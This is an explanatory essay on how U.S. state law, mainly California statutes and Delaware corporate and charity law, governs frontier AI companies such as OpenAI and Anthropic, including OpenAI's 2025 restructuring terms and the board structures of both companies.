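# How U.S. States Came to Govern Global AI Developers

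## Why a few American states have power over AI companies

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People all over the world use these models, but much of the law that binds the companies comes from individual American states. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety statutes for frontier developers, and most of the developers operate under Delaware corporate law. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, two elected state lawyers, negotiated the terms on which OpenAI could restructure.

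California's safety statute, SB 53 of September 2025, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). A foundation model is a general-purpose model that can serve many applications. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

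### How American law divides power

The U.S. Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states, as the Tenth Amendment spells out. One of those federal powers is to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. Courts read it broadly, and Congress could almost certainly use it to write a national law for AI developers.

States need no such list because each has a general authority, which lawyers call the police power, to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of its people. Most of the ordinary law that applies to a company is therefore state law, including the law on contracts, injuries, consumer fraud and the supervision of charities. Founders also have to get a corporation's charter from a state, because Congress has never passed a general incorporation law for business companies.

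State and federal authority overlap, and where they conflict, valid federal law overrides state law, a principle lawyers call preemption. When Congress has passed nothing on a subject, states can usually act, within limits that courts have drawn from the Constitution's commerce clause. Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), a policy briefing, says that most AI crosses state lines and "would be regulated by the federal government". That is a fair guess about who ought to regulate a national market, but the law only allows Congress to regulate interstate business and does not require it to.

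Congress has not passed a binding statute on frontier AI. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found no federal law establishing broad authority over the development or use of AI. The Weaker Party's *From CRS* (2026) reposted its summary. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study covering events through June 2026, describes the state bills on frontier models as a response to the lack of a federal framework.

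There was still no federal statute on frontier AI in the first week of December 2026. On 3 December the White House announced dates for safety pledges that six companies had made in September. The companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by the end of the year, in the wording Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Three days later Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the pledges were still voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work. A company that ignored the pledges would embarrass itself in Washington but would not be breaking any such statute.

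The federal government also has some power over AI companies. On 12 June 2026, it used export-control law to block non-U.S. citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. Older federal laws can therefore be applied to a frontier developer quickly. But the directive only restricted who could use the models, and did not regulate how Anthropic assessed their dangers or what it told the public about them. State legislators took up those matters.

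Legislators across most of the country introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 alone, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Few of those bills concerned frontier models, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the strictest of them, SB 1047, in September 2024. Milder bills became law. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and by October 2026 the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also listed Illinois among the states with such laws.

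The states regulated AI companies against the wishes of the Trump administration. In June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more, six months after the president had warned them against it. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* argues that only preemption by Congress can fully stop the growth of such laws. That seems right for the overall trend, though a court can still strike down a particular law.

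### What a state attorney general does

A state's attorney general is its chief legal officer, who advises state agencies, represents the state in court, and sues on the public's behalf. In most states, including California and Delaware, voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so an attorney general can pursue a company that the governor would rather leave alone.

State attorneys general have several duties that bear on AI companies. They enforce state consumer-protection laws against deceptive business practices. They supervise charities, because a charity has no stockholders to sue if its directors misuse its property. They also enforce new statutes that legislatures pass. Under SB 53, the California attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the act protects certain employees who bring safety concerns to that office, as Latham & Watkins notes.

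A state attorney general works more like a litigator than a regulator. The federal Food and Drug Administration writes rules for a whole industry and reviews new drugs before anyone can sell them. An attorney general usually starts with a suspicion about one company, legally compels it to hand over documents, and then sues, settles or drops the matter. Outsiders tend to overlook the settlements, which can contain many pages of detailed obligations that no legislature voted on. The company may accept them because a trial would be slower, more expensive and riskier. One official's judgment about what to demand can then become a rule that the company must follow for years.

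### Five bases of authority

A state needs a legal ground, or basis of authority, to act against a company, and the company's importance alone is not enough. For AI developers, there are five such grounds.

Incorporation is the narrowest and most exclusive source of a state's power over a company. A corporation exists under the law of the one state that chartered it, and that law controls its internal governance, such as directors' duties to stockholders, wherever the company does business. Lawyers call this the internal affairs doctrine.

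A state where an AI company has its headquarters has power over what the company does there. The company's managers, offices and many of its employees are in the state, and the state's courts can hear almost any claim against the company.

Charitable assets are property held for a charitable purpose, and the law forbids diverting them to private gain. A state's attorney general can go to court to protect them. This old branch of law came to matter for AI because OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015.

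A state can set conditions on the products and services that companies sell to its residents. In principle, it does not matter where a company is based, so one with its offices in Texas or France can come under a Californian rule by doing business with Californians.

State officials can sue a company when its conduct harms people in their state. They can do so under general laws on deception or public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares), even if the legislature has passed no laws about AI.

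Some of these grounds are easier for a company to escape than others. It can reincorporate elsewhere if its board and stockholders agree, and it can move its head office if it accepts some disruption and the loss of some staff. Giving up every customer in California would be harder, and moving does not release property already pledged to charity.

### Where the companies are

Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta state where they are incorporated and headquartered on the covers of the annual reports they file with federal securities regulators. The entries below follow the reports for 2024. Since October 2025, OpenAI has run its business through OpenAI Group PBC, a Delaware public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' returns.

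Anthropic has the same form. It used the name "Anthropic, PBC" when it announced a confidential draft filing for a stock offering (Anthropic, 2026), and a lobbying registration with the Clerk of the House of Representatives lists a San Francisco address for the company. The source for its state of incorporation is weaker. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a commercial site's reconstruction for investors, describes it as a Delaware company.

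SpaceX absorbed the parent company of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, on 2 February 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. The relevant address is now SpaceX's, as given in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that June.

| Developer | State of incorporation | Head office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (OpenAI Group PBC) | Delaware | San Francisco, California |
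| Anthropic (Anthropic, PBC) | Delaware | San Francisco, California |
| Google (Alphabet Inc.) | Delaware | Mountain View, California |
| Meta (Meta Platforms, Inc.) | Delaware | Menlo Park, California |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Texas | Starbase, Texas |

Four of the five companies are incorporated in Delaware and based in California, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Large American companies usually incorporated in Delaware long before language models existed, and the engineers and investors were already in the San Francisco Bay Area. SpaceX is both incorporated and based in Texas. California's SB 53 can still cover xAI, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power used to train its model, regardless of where the company has its offices.

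### When a state counts as a de facto governor

Any government can tax or sue a multinational company that does business on its territory, so the phrase *de facto governor* is more useful if it is reserved for an authority that in practice sets binding terms for conduct far beyond its territory, without a mandate to govern that wider area. An authority qualifies only if it can require or stop conduct, the conduct has effects worldwide, and no higher authority sets the same terms.

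A state governs AI companies when it can require or stop their conduct, and otherwise it only influences them. A state that buys AI software can write safety conditions into the contract, but a company that dislikes the conditions can give up the sale and change nothing. Persuasion is weaker still. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, took no position on any particular bill and hoped that California's governance could set "a trailblazing example with worldwide impact". Other governments may follow an example or ignore it. By the same test, the White House pledges of 2026 are also influence, even though the federal government is more powerful than a state.

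Agreements signed under threat of a lawsuit are harder to classify as persuasion or compulsion. In a memorandum of 27 October 2025, California's attorney general set conditions for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI consented to them. But the attorney general could have gone to court to try to block the deal, so OpenAI's consent was much closer to compulsion than to persuasion.

Worldwide effect depends on whether a company can confine its compliance to one place. California passed two AI laws in 2025 that come out differently. SB 243 makes operators of companion chatbots remind users who are minors, every three hours, that they are talking to software. An operator could switch that reminder on for Californians and nobody else. SB 53 makes a large frontier developer publish a company-wide account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, which the law also obliges it to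 follow. A developer typically trains a model once and then offers it in many countries, so a test or a safeguard that it adds to the model to satisfy California reaches a user in Nairobi as surely as one in Fresno. (How much SB 53 has in fact changed what developers do is a separate matter.)

Only the federal government has authority over an American state, so a state's power over AI companies depends on whether federal law covers the same terms. In June 2026, the federal government decided which nationalities could use Mythos and Fable, and the states had no say. But no federal statute overrode California's requirement that developers publish a plan for catastrophic risk.

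The European Union's AI Act also binds American developers that sell in the EU, and CSIS judges that it covers more models, risks and harms than any U.S. state law. But the EU cannot set aside a California statute, so the EU and a state can both be de facto governors of the same company. Calling a state a de facto governor therefore does not mean that it governs alone or that its rules are the strictest. Congress could end much of the states' power over AI companies with a single act.

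### Cities, provinces and Länder elsewhere

No subnational government outside the United States appears to have comparable power over a leading developer. The closest examples are in China, where Shenzhen is home to Tencent and Shanghai to several smaller AI companies. Both cities passed AI regulations in 2022, mainly to promote the industry. But the central government sets the rules that Chinese chatbots must meet, and China is a unitary state whose central authorities can annul local regulations.

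Germany's sixteen states, the Länder, belong to a federation, as California does, but they have less power over AI companies. They do have some. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek to Apple and Google as unlawful. But German company law is federal, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for such models promise to give that office, not any Land, an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it.

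The same overview analyses more than forty regulatory documents. The Chinese documents it names are all national, while the American legislation it names comes entirely from states, including Utah, Arkansas and Montana. The U.S. federal documents it names are an action plan and a voluntary risk-management guide. The overview uses its own selection of documents, so this pattern only suggests that the American arrangement is unusual.

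The rest of the explanation is where frontier developers are located. When Bommasani and colleagues listed noteworthy frontier models in March 2025, five of the eight came from the developers in the table above and the other three from China. A province or a Land could have every power that California has and still govern little of frontier AI because it had no frontier developer to regulate.

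## Incorporation: what Delaware law controls inside an AI company

No frontier developer has its head office in Delaware, but Delaware law governs how directors run OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta. It determines how directors get their seats, what duties they owe and to whom, and who can sue them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling stock to the public, confirms that it is a Delaware corporation.

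### One company, one state's law

Under the internal affairs doctrine, only one state regulates the relationships among a corporation, its directors and its stockholders. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) that a corporation could otherwise face conflicting demands. For example, if one state gave preferred stockholders a veto over mergers and another did not, a merger they opposed could be void in the first state and valid in the second.

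The case also showed a limit of the doctrine. An Illinois law let a state official hold up takeover bids for companies with ties to Illinois, including some chartered in other states. Illinois defended the law as regulation of internal affairs. The Court rejected that defense because a takeover bid is an outsider's offer to buy stockholders' shares, not an internal affair of the company, and it struck down the law.

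In 1987, in *CTS v. Dynamics*, the Supreme Court upheld an Indiana law that stopped anyone who bought a controlling block of shares from voting them unless the other stockholders agreed. The law covered only corporations chartered in Indiana, though bidders and stockholders could live anywhere. So a state can write a governance rule with nationwide effects if it applies the rule only to its own corporations.

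California claims the power to apply some of its corporate law to companies incorporated in other states. Section 2115 of its Corporations Code covers such a company if, roughly, more than half of its business is in California (averaging its property, payroll and sales) and Californians hold more than half of its voting stock. The section requires the company to follow California's rules on electing and removing directors, paying dividends and approving mergers, among other things. In 1982 a California appeals court enforced one of these rules, on how stockholders cast their votes for directors, against a Utah corporation.

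Delaware's courts will not apply section 2115 to a Delaware corporation. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), a venture capital fund wanted to block the merger of Examen, a Delaware corporation based in California. The fund held most of the preferred stock, so it could have vetoed the merger under section 2115, which gave preferred stockholders a separate vote. Under Delaware law, they voted together with the other stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that only Delaware law applied and that the U.S. Constitution required this result. The U.S. Supreme Court has never settled the question, so the answer may still depend on which state's court decides first.

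The dispute has limited importance for AI companies. Section 2115 exempts companies listed on the main stock exchanges, including Alphabet, Meta and now Anthropic. OpenAI is still private, but it sells worldwide and has large investors outside California, so the section may well not apply to it either.

California has had more success applying its own law to disputes that are not purely internal. In *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), a California appeals court let the former chief executive of a Delaware corporation go ahead with a claim that the company had forced him out for reporting possible wrongdoing. Choosing a chief executive is normally an internal affair, but the court reasoned that retaliating against a whistleblower also affects the public, so California law could apply to the claim.

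### What directors have to weigh

At an ordinary Delaware corporation, such as Alphabet or Meta, directors must aim at the company's long-term value for its stockholders. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that they may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta stockholder argued that the directors should also count the damage Meta did to the wider economy, since most stockholders own shares in many companies. The Court of Chancery, where judges decide Delaware's corporate disputes without a jury, dismissed the claim. Meta's directors could still hold back a dangerous model, but they would have to justify the delay as good for Meta in the long run.

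OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires their boards to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the company's charter. The statute does not rank or weight these interests. Anthropic's charter names its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

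Under Section 365(b), the public benefit provisions create no duty from directors to the people who are supposed to benefit. The section also protects directors from stockholders by treating a balancing decision as satisfying their duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

The first court decision on these duties came on 29 July 2026, thirteen years after Delaware created the public benefit corporation. In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, stockholders of MPower Financing, a student-loan company short of cash, challenged a rescue that could lift two investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price for stockholders. The judge held that this rule cannot bind directors of a public benefit corporation, because they must balance three interests (Simmerman,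 Greecher and colleagues, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*).

The judge then dismissed the case under section 365(b). The stockholders had conceded that the directors had no conflict of interest, and had challenged only the search for better offers, not how the directors had balanced competing interests overall. Greco and Guarnera conclude that the section works like the business judgment rule, under which courts leave informed and honest business decisions alone. A board that delays a profitable model for safety should therefore be protected. Unfortunately, the same protection covers a board that gives safety a little weight but revenue much more.

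At least every two years, the company must give stockholders a statement of the objectives the board has set for the public benefit, how it measures progress, the facts about that progress and how well it thinks it has done. But the board picks the measures, and the company doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, says OpenAI has to report publicly only because the attorneys general insisted.

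### Who may sue over the balance

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the company's shares together. At OpenAI's latest reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is worth $25 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It would take 5,000 employees with $5 million of stock each to reach that figure.

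The rule is much looser for a company listed on a national exchange. Its stockholders need 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million on the day they sue, whichever is less. Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Two percent of that is about $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies.

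*Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives the offering price as $83, at which $2 million comes to about 24,100 shares. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) puts the first day's close at just over $97, which lowers the number to about 20,600. Some early employees may well own that many individually. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and on its first day of trading the required holding would drop from $25 billion, at today's valuation, to $2 million.

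A stockholder who meets the threshold must still satisfy other requirements to sue. Most of these cases would be derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The stockholder must normally have owned shares when the board acted, and must show why the court should not leave the decision to sue to the board.

Damages are also unlikely. Delaware lets a charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty, and most large companies' charters do so. Under section 365(c), an unconflicted director's failure to balance the required interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. A stockholder who won would therefore usually get an order against the decision but no money from the directors.

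### Control outside the stockholders' hands

Founders who find the default rules too weak can change them in the charter. Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, has the board manage the corporation unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. It also allows a charter to give the board's powers and duties to other people. OpenAI's charter uses this section to require directors to consider only the company's mission, not profit, on safety and security issues.

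Section 141 also lets a charter give one class of shares the sole right to elect certain directors. Only holders of that class can then vote to remove those directors without cause. The shares need not carry any right to dividends or sale proceeds, so a company can give power over its board to someone with no financial stake in it.

Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect directors through a special class of stock, Class T. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) set out the original plan, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. Under the company's S-1, Class T directors make up a majority of the board's authorized seats, and the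 trust can generally remove them as well as elect them.

The trustees' right to elect a majority of the board does little if they leave seats empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found that in early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-seat board. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. The trust agreement was also not public.

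The seven co-founders also hold power through a single Class F share, owned by a company they control. According to the S-1, the share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and on the directors whom the trust does not elect. Investors who buy Anthropic stock on Nasdaq can therefore be outvoted on every board seat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust can check outside investors, but it can check insiders only when they are divided.

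OpenAI gave the equivalent power to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's special shares give it the sole right to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, as well as the right to remove them. Other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain. The critics worried mainly that the two boards had almost the same members, so the foundation's directors would mostly be supervising themselves.

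The difference between a trust and a nonprofit matters to Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, because she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". If the foundation's directors kept a reckless board in office, she could sue them for violating the charity's purpose.

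Delaware's attorney general has no comparable role at Anthropic. The public benefit statute does not mention the attorney general, and the company is not a charity. She might argue that a trust set up for humanity's benefit is charitable in substance, but nobody appears to have tested that argument. She can also ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but she seems unlikely to do this to a trillion-dollar company over one disputed decision.

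At both companies, the Court of Chancery can decide who validly holds a board seat, undo an act that violates the charter, and make trustees follow the terms of their trust. But it can act only when someone with standing brings a case, and it cannot replace a lawfully chosen board just because a different one would be more careful.

### A release that the safety staff oppose

Suppose the safety staff at one of these companies write to the board that a new model would substantially help someone build a biological weapon. The directors read the memo, hear the head of research argue that the staff have overstated the danger, and vote to release the model.

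A stockholder who meets the section 367 threshold could claim that the board failed to balance the interests, and ask for an order to stop the release. The claim would probably fail. The directors read the warning, so they were informed, and owning company stock does not by itself give them a conflict. Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. The claim would look much stronger if management had kept the memo from the board, or if a director stood to earn a bonus from a Friday launch.

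At OpenAI, the stockholder could sue to enforce the charter instead of the balancing duty, because the charter forbids the directors to consider profit when deciding a safety question. Arguably, neither the 2% threshold nor the protection in section 365(b) would apply to that suit, though no Delaware court seems to have ruled on this. The stockholder would still need evidence that profit swayed the vote, which board minutes are unlikely to record.

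A stockholder with far fewer shares could try an oversight claim, which Delaware courts have recognized since the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Directors are disloyal if, in bad faith, they set up no system for monitoring the company's central risks or knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had killed three people, because the board had no system for overseeing food safety.

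However, judges have mostly limited oversight claims to companies that broke the law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed one against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers, partly because the directors had not knowingly let the company break any law. The hypothetical case could therefore depend on another state's statute. If the release violated the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires the company to follow, and the directors knew it, the stockholder would have a much stronger claim, because Delaware does not let directors break the law on purpose, even for profit. The usual charter clause shielding directors from damages would not protect them either.

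Even a strong claim might come too late. The Court of Chancery can hear an urgent case within days, but a stockholder would have to learn of the memo before Friday. After the release, a judge could order the company to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but could not recall one that people had already downloaded. Damages would depend on the company's losses rather than the harm to the public, so there might be none if a dangerous model made money.

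The people with power over the board could act without proving anything to a judge. Anthropic's trust could replace the directors it had elected, though probably not within a few days. At OpenAI, a committee of the foundation's board can halt a release. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, could also sue the foundation's directors if they neglected the mission. Safety staff have no claim under Delaware corporate law as employees and could sue only as stockholders, on the same terms as any other stockholder.

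Someone whom the model later harmed could sue the company without relying on Delaware corporate law. A victim in Ohio, for example, could sue under Ohio tort or product liability law. The internal affairs doctrine would be no defense, because a company's treatment of outsiders is not an internal affair. The victim would still have to prove the case, but would not need to own shares or show that the directors had acted in bad faith.

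Delaware's legislature can change the rules for the boards of all its corporations, as it did in 2025 when it rewrote those on directors' conflicts of interest. It could require every frontier developer incorporated in the state to have a safety committee with a veto over releases. That rule would apply wherever those companies did business, unless they reincorporated elsewhere, but it would not cover xAI, which belongs to a Texas corporation. If Delaware required every model to pass a particular test before sale, it would be regulating a product. It has no more power to do that than any other state, and its market has only about a million people.

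## Charitable assets: how two attorneys general set terms for OpenAI

In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, used charity law to influence who controls OpenAI and how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Delaware corporate law lets a company's directors decide how much weight safety deserves, but charity law leaves OpenAI's directors less freedom because the business grew out of a nonprofit whose property has to serve a stated purpose.

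### Why a charity's property keeps its purpose

A charity's directors must use donated money for the purpose written in the charity's founding documents. Neither they nor the donors own the money. The directors cannot keep it for themselves or move it to an unrelated cause just because they now prefer it. If the original purpose becomes impossible or impractical, a court can approve a similar one under a rule called *cy pres* (Law French for "as near"). The restriction still applies when the property changes form, so a charity that invests a donation in shares must use the shares for the same purpose.

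A charity can still turn its business over to investors if it gets a fair price and keeps the proceeds for charity. In the 1990s Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company, and state regulators made it endow two health foundations with more than $3 billion. A health foundation can pursue much the same purpose as a nonprofit insurer. But OpenAI's nonprofit existed to ensure that a technology benefits everyone, which is harder to do with money alone if somebody else controls it.

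The beneficiaries of a family trust can sue a trustee who cheats them, but a charity usually has no named beneficiaries. Judges have been reluctant to let any member of the public sue in their place, since a large charity could then spend much of its money on lawyers. The common law gave the job to the attorney general. A charity's directors can usually sue as well, and sometimes a donor can, but if the attorney general decides not to act, there is often nobody else to bring a case.

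In California, this power comes from the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. The act covers "foreign" nonprofits, those chartered outside California, if they do business or hold assets in the state, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. OpenAI, Inc., the original nonprofit, is incorporated in Delaware but has been based in California since it started, so it had to deal with the attorneys general of both states.

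It is less clear how far California may go in telling a Delaware nonprofit's board what to do. Critics who petitioned Bonta in April 2025 argued that the internal affairs doctrine did not prevent him from acting. In a footnote to its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI declined to argue the point while it was in "productive cooperation" with both offices. No judge had to decide the question, and Bonta and OpenAI later left it open in the memorandum, which describes the directors' duties as duties under Delaware law.

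### The first plan and its reversal

OpenAI's founders created the nonprofit in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Donations could not cover the cost of computing power, so in 2019 the board set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and transferred assets to it. The company capped investors' returns, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit also received a stake worth as much as the assets it gave up, based on an independent valuation.

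By 2024 OpenAI wanted a more conventional structure. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan came out. Bonta's office, which was already investigating, wrote to OpenAI to ask about the plan and the value of the company's assets, and gave it until 8 January 2025 to respond (The Markup, 2025).

OpenAI published the plan on 27 December 2024. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain later compared this plan with the final outcome. Under the plan, the nonprofit would have owned a minority stake in the company, which press reports in January valued at about $30 billion, but would have had no control over it. Bonta and Jennings would have supervised a rich grantmaker that had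 no say over AI models.

Critics objected to the price, but more fundamentally to the nonprofit's loss of control. Paying for medical research is good work, but it is not the purpose OpenAI's founders stated for their nonprofit. On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charitable assets. They argued that OpenAI had already breached a charitable trust and violated the terms of its federal tax exemption.

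On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later it answered the petition, denied any breach and complained that the critics echoed its competitors. It still wanted to replace the capped-profit structure, because many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds and those who invested had made their money conditional on near-term changes.

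Delaware's account attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Both had an interest in claiming credit, and OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit from Elon Musk and much public criticism. But OpenAI's own letter lists its discussions with both offices among the reasons for the board's decision, so the attorneys general probably influenced it.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had long argued that OpenAI was functioning as a for-profit, even though a nonprofit controlled it on paper. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject a later proposal to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the business.

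In September the two attorneys general brought product safety into the review. After reports linking chatbots to several suicides, they met with OpenAI and wrote to its board. They reminded the directors that the restructuring was "subject to review", according to *Too Much Chatter?*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye. In a passage that MLex (2025) quoted, they wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission". Bonta and Jennings were using a question about corporate structure to press for safer products. This worked to a degree, since paragraph 12 of the memorandum commits OpenAI to keep taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers.

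The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, and Bonta told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received about 27%. Jennings had hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to advise her on whether the deal was fair to the nonprofit.

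### The terms of October 2025

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed their memorandum the day before. Paragraph 2 guarantees the foundation's power over the board of OpenAI Group PBC for as long as the foundation holds its special Class N shares. Paragraph 7 also requires the company to get the foundation's written approval for several kinds of decisions, including changing its mission, selling the business and creating new shares with votes on directors. However, the foundation's board may give up the Class N shares, which would end the guarantee in paragraph 2.

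Paragraph 8 of the memorandum is the source of the charter clause that forbids the company's directors to consider profit when deciding safety and security issues. The memorandum does not define those issues, although they include everything the foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides. Releasing a model must be one of them, but a contract with the military might not be, and lobbying against a safety bill probably isn't.

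The committee has the most direct power over AI models. Paragraph 9 makes it a committee of the foundation, not of the company, and provides for a contract giving it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. Under paragraph 10, its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all of that board's meetings. The chair is Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. A board resolution of September 2024 sets out the committee's powers in more detail, but OpenAI had not published it two years later.

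Other paragraphs help the attorney general monitor the company. Paragraph 17 requires it to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Paragraph 18 requires its senior executives to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a foundation board committee to be available twice a year.

Paragraph 19 requires the foundation to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in its own Class N rights. The foundation must also give notice before either organization moves its headquarters out of California. Paragraph 1 commits both to staying, but only as far as the mission and the directors' duties allow, so the attorney general cannot veto a move, though he has three weeks to argue against it or go to court. Under paragraph 20, he can hire experts to review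 any of these transactions at the foundation's expense, and the 21 days do not start until the notice is complete.

Under paragraph 24, the Superior Court in San Francisco hears any dispute. The memorandum has no expiry date, and paragraph 27 allows termination only if both sides agree in writing. OpenAI therefore cannot end the agreement on its own, but a friendlier attorney general could agree to end it.

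Delaware's statement contains most of the same terms. Not For Private Gain (2026) matched the two documents paragraph by paragraph in a report on OpenAI's first year under the new structure.

| Term | California memorandum | Delaware statement |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and can remove directors | 2 | 1 |
| Foundation must approve major changes | 7 | 5 |
| Mission alone in safety decisions | 8 | 6 |
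| Safety and Security Committee | 9–11 | 7–9 |
| Annual public report | 17 | 15 |
| Regular meetings with the attorney general | 18 | 16 |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | 19 | 17 |
| Outside experts at the foundation's expense | 20 | 18 |
| Headquarters in California | 1, 19(d) | None |

The promise to stay in California, in the last row, has little to do with humanity's interest in AGI. The memorandum opens by praising the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed the promise among his achievements. The promise also has a legal use, because his authority over a Delaware nonprofit depends on its doing business or holding assets in California.

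### Why OpenAI agreed, and what happens if it breaks its word

Bonta and Jennings could get these terms without winning a case, as long as OpenAI believed they might sue. Investors were waiting for the restructuring, and a lawsuit could have delayed it by a year or more even if OpenAI eventually won. Another committee and some quarterly meetings were a small burden by comparison.

The attorneys general also had reasons to prefer a deal. A judge could have blocked the restructuring or awarded the nonprofit a bigger share, but probably would not have ordered quarterly meetings or an office in San Francisco, because charity law does not require either. In a negotiation, the attorneys general could ask for anything OpenAI would accept. They also might have lost in court, because it was unsettled how far California's authority extended and whether OpenAI had breached any trust.

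The disadvantage of this method is that nobody outside the talks knows what the officials could have gotten by holding out. The public had no formal part in the negotiations, and the officials lost much of their bargaining power once the deal closed.

The memorandum sets no fines for breaking its terms. Bonta could ask the San Francisco court to order compliance. That would be fairly simple if OpenAI had failed to file a report, but much harder if the claim were that profit had influenced a safety decision. The nonprofit is the only OpenAI entity named as a party, so a judge might have to enforce the terms against the company through the nonprofit's control of it.

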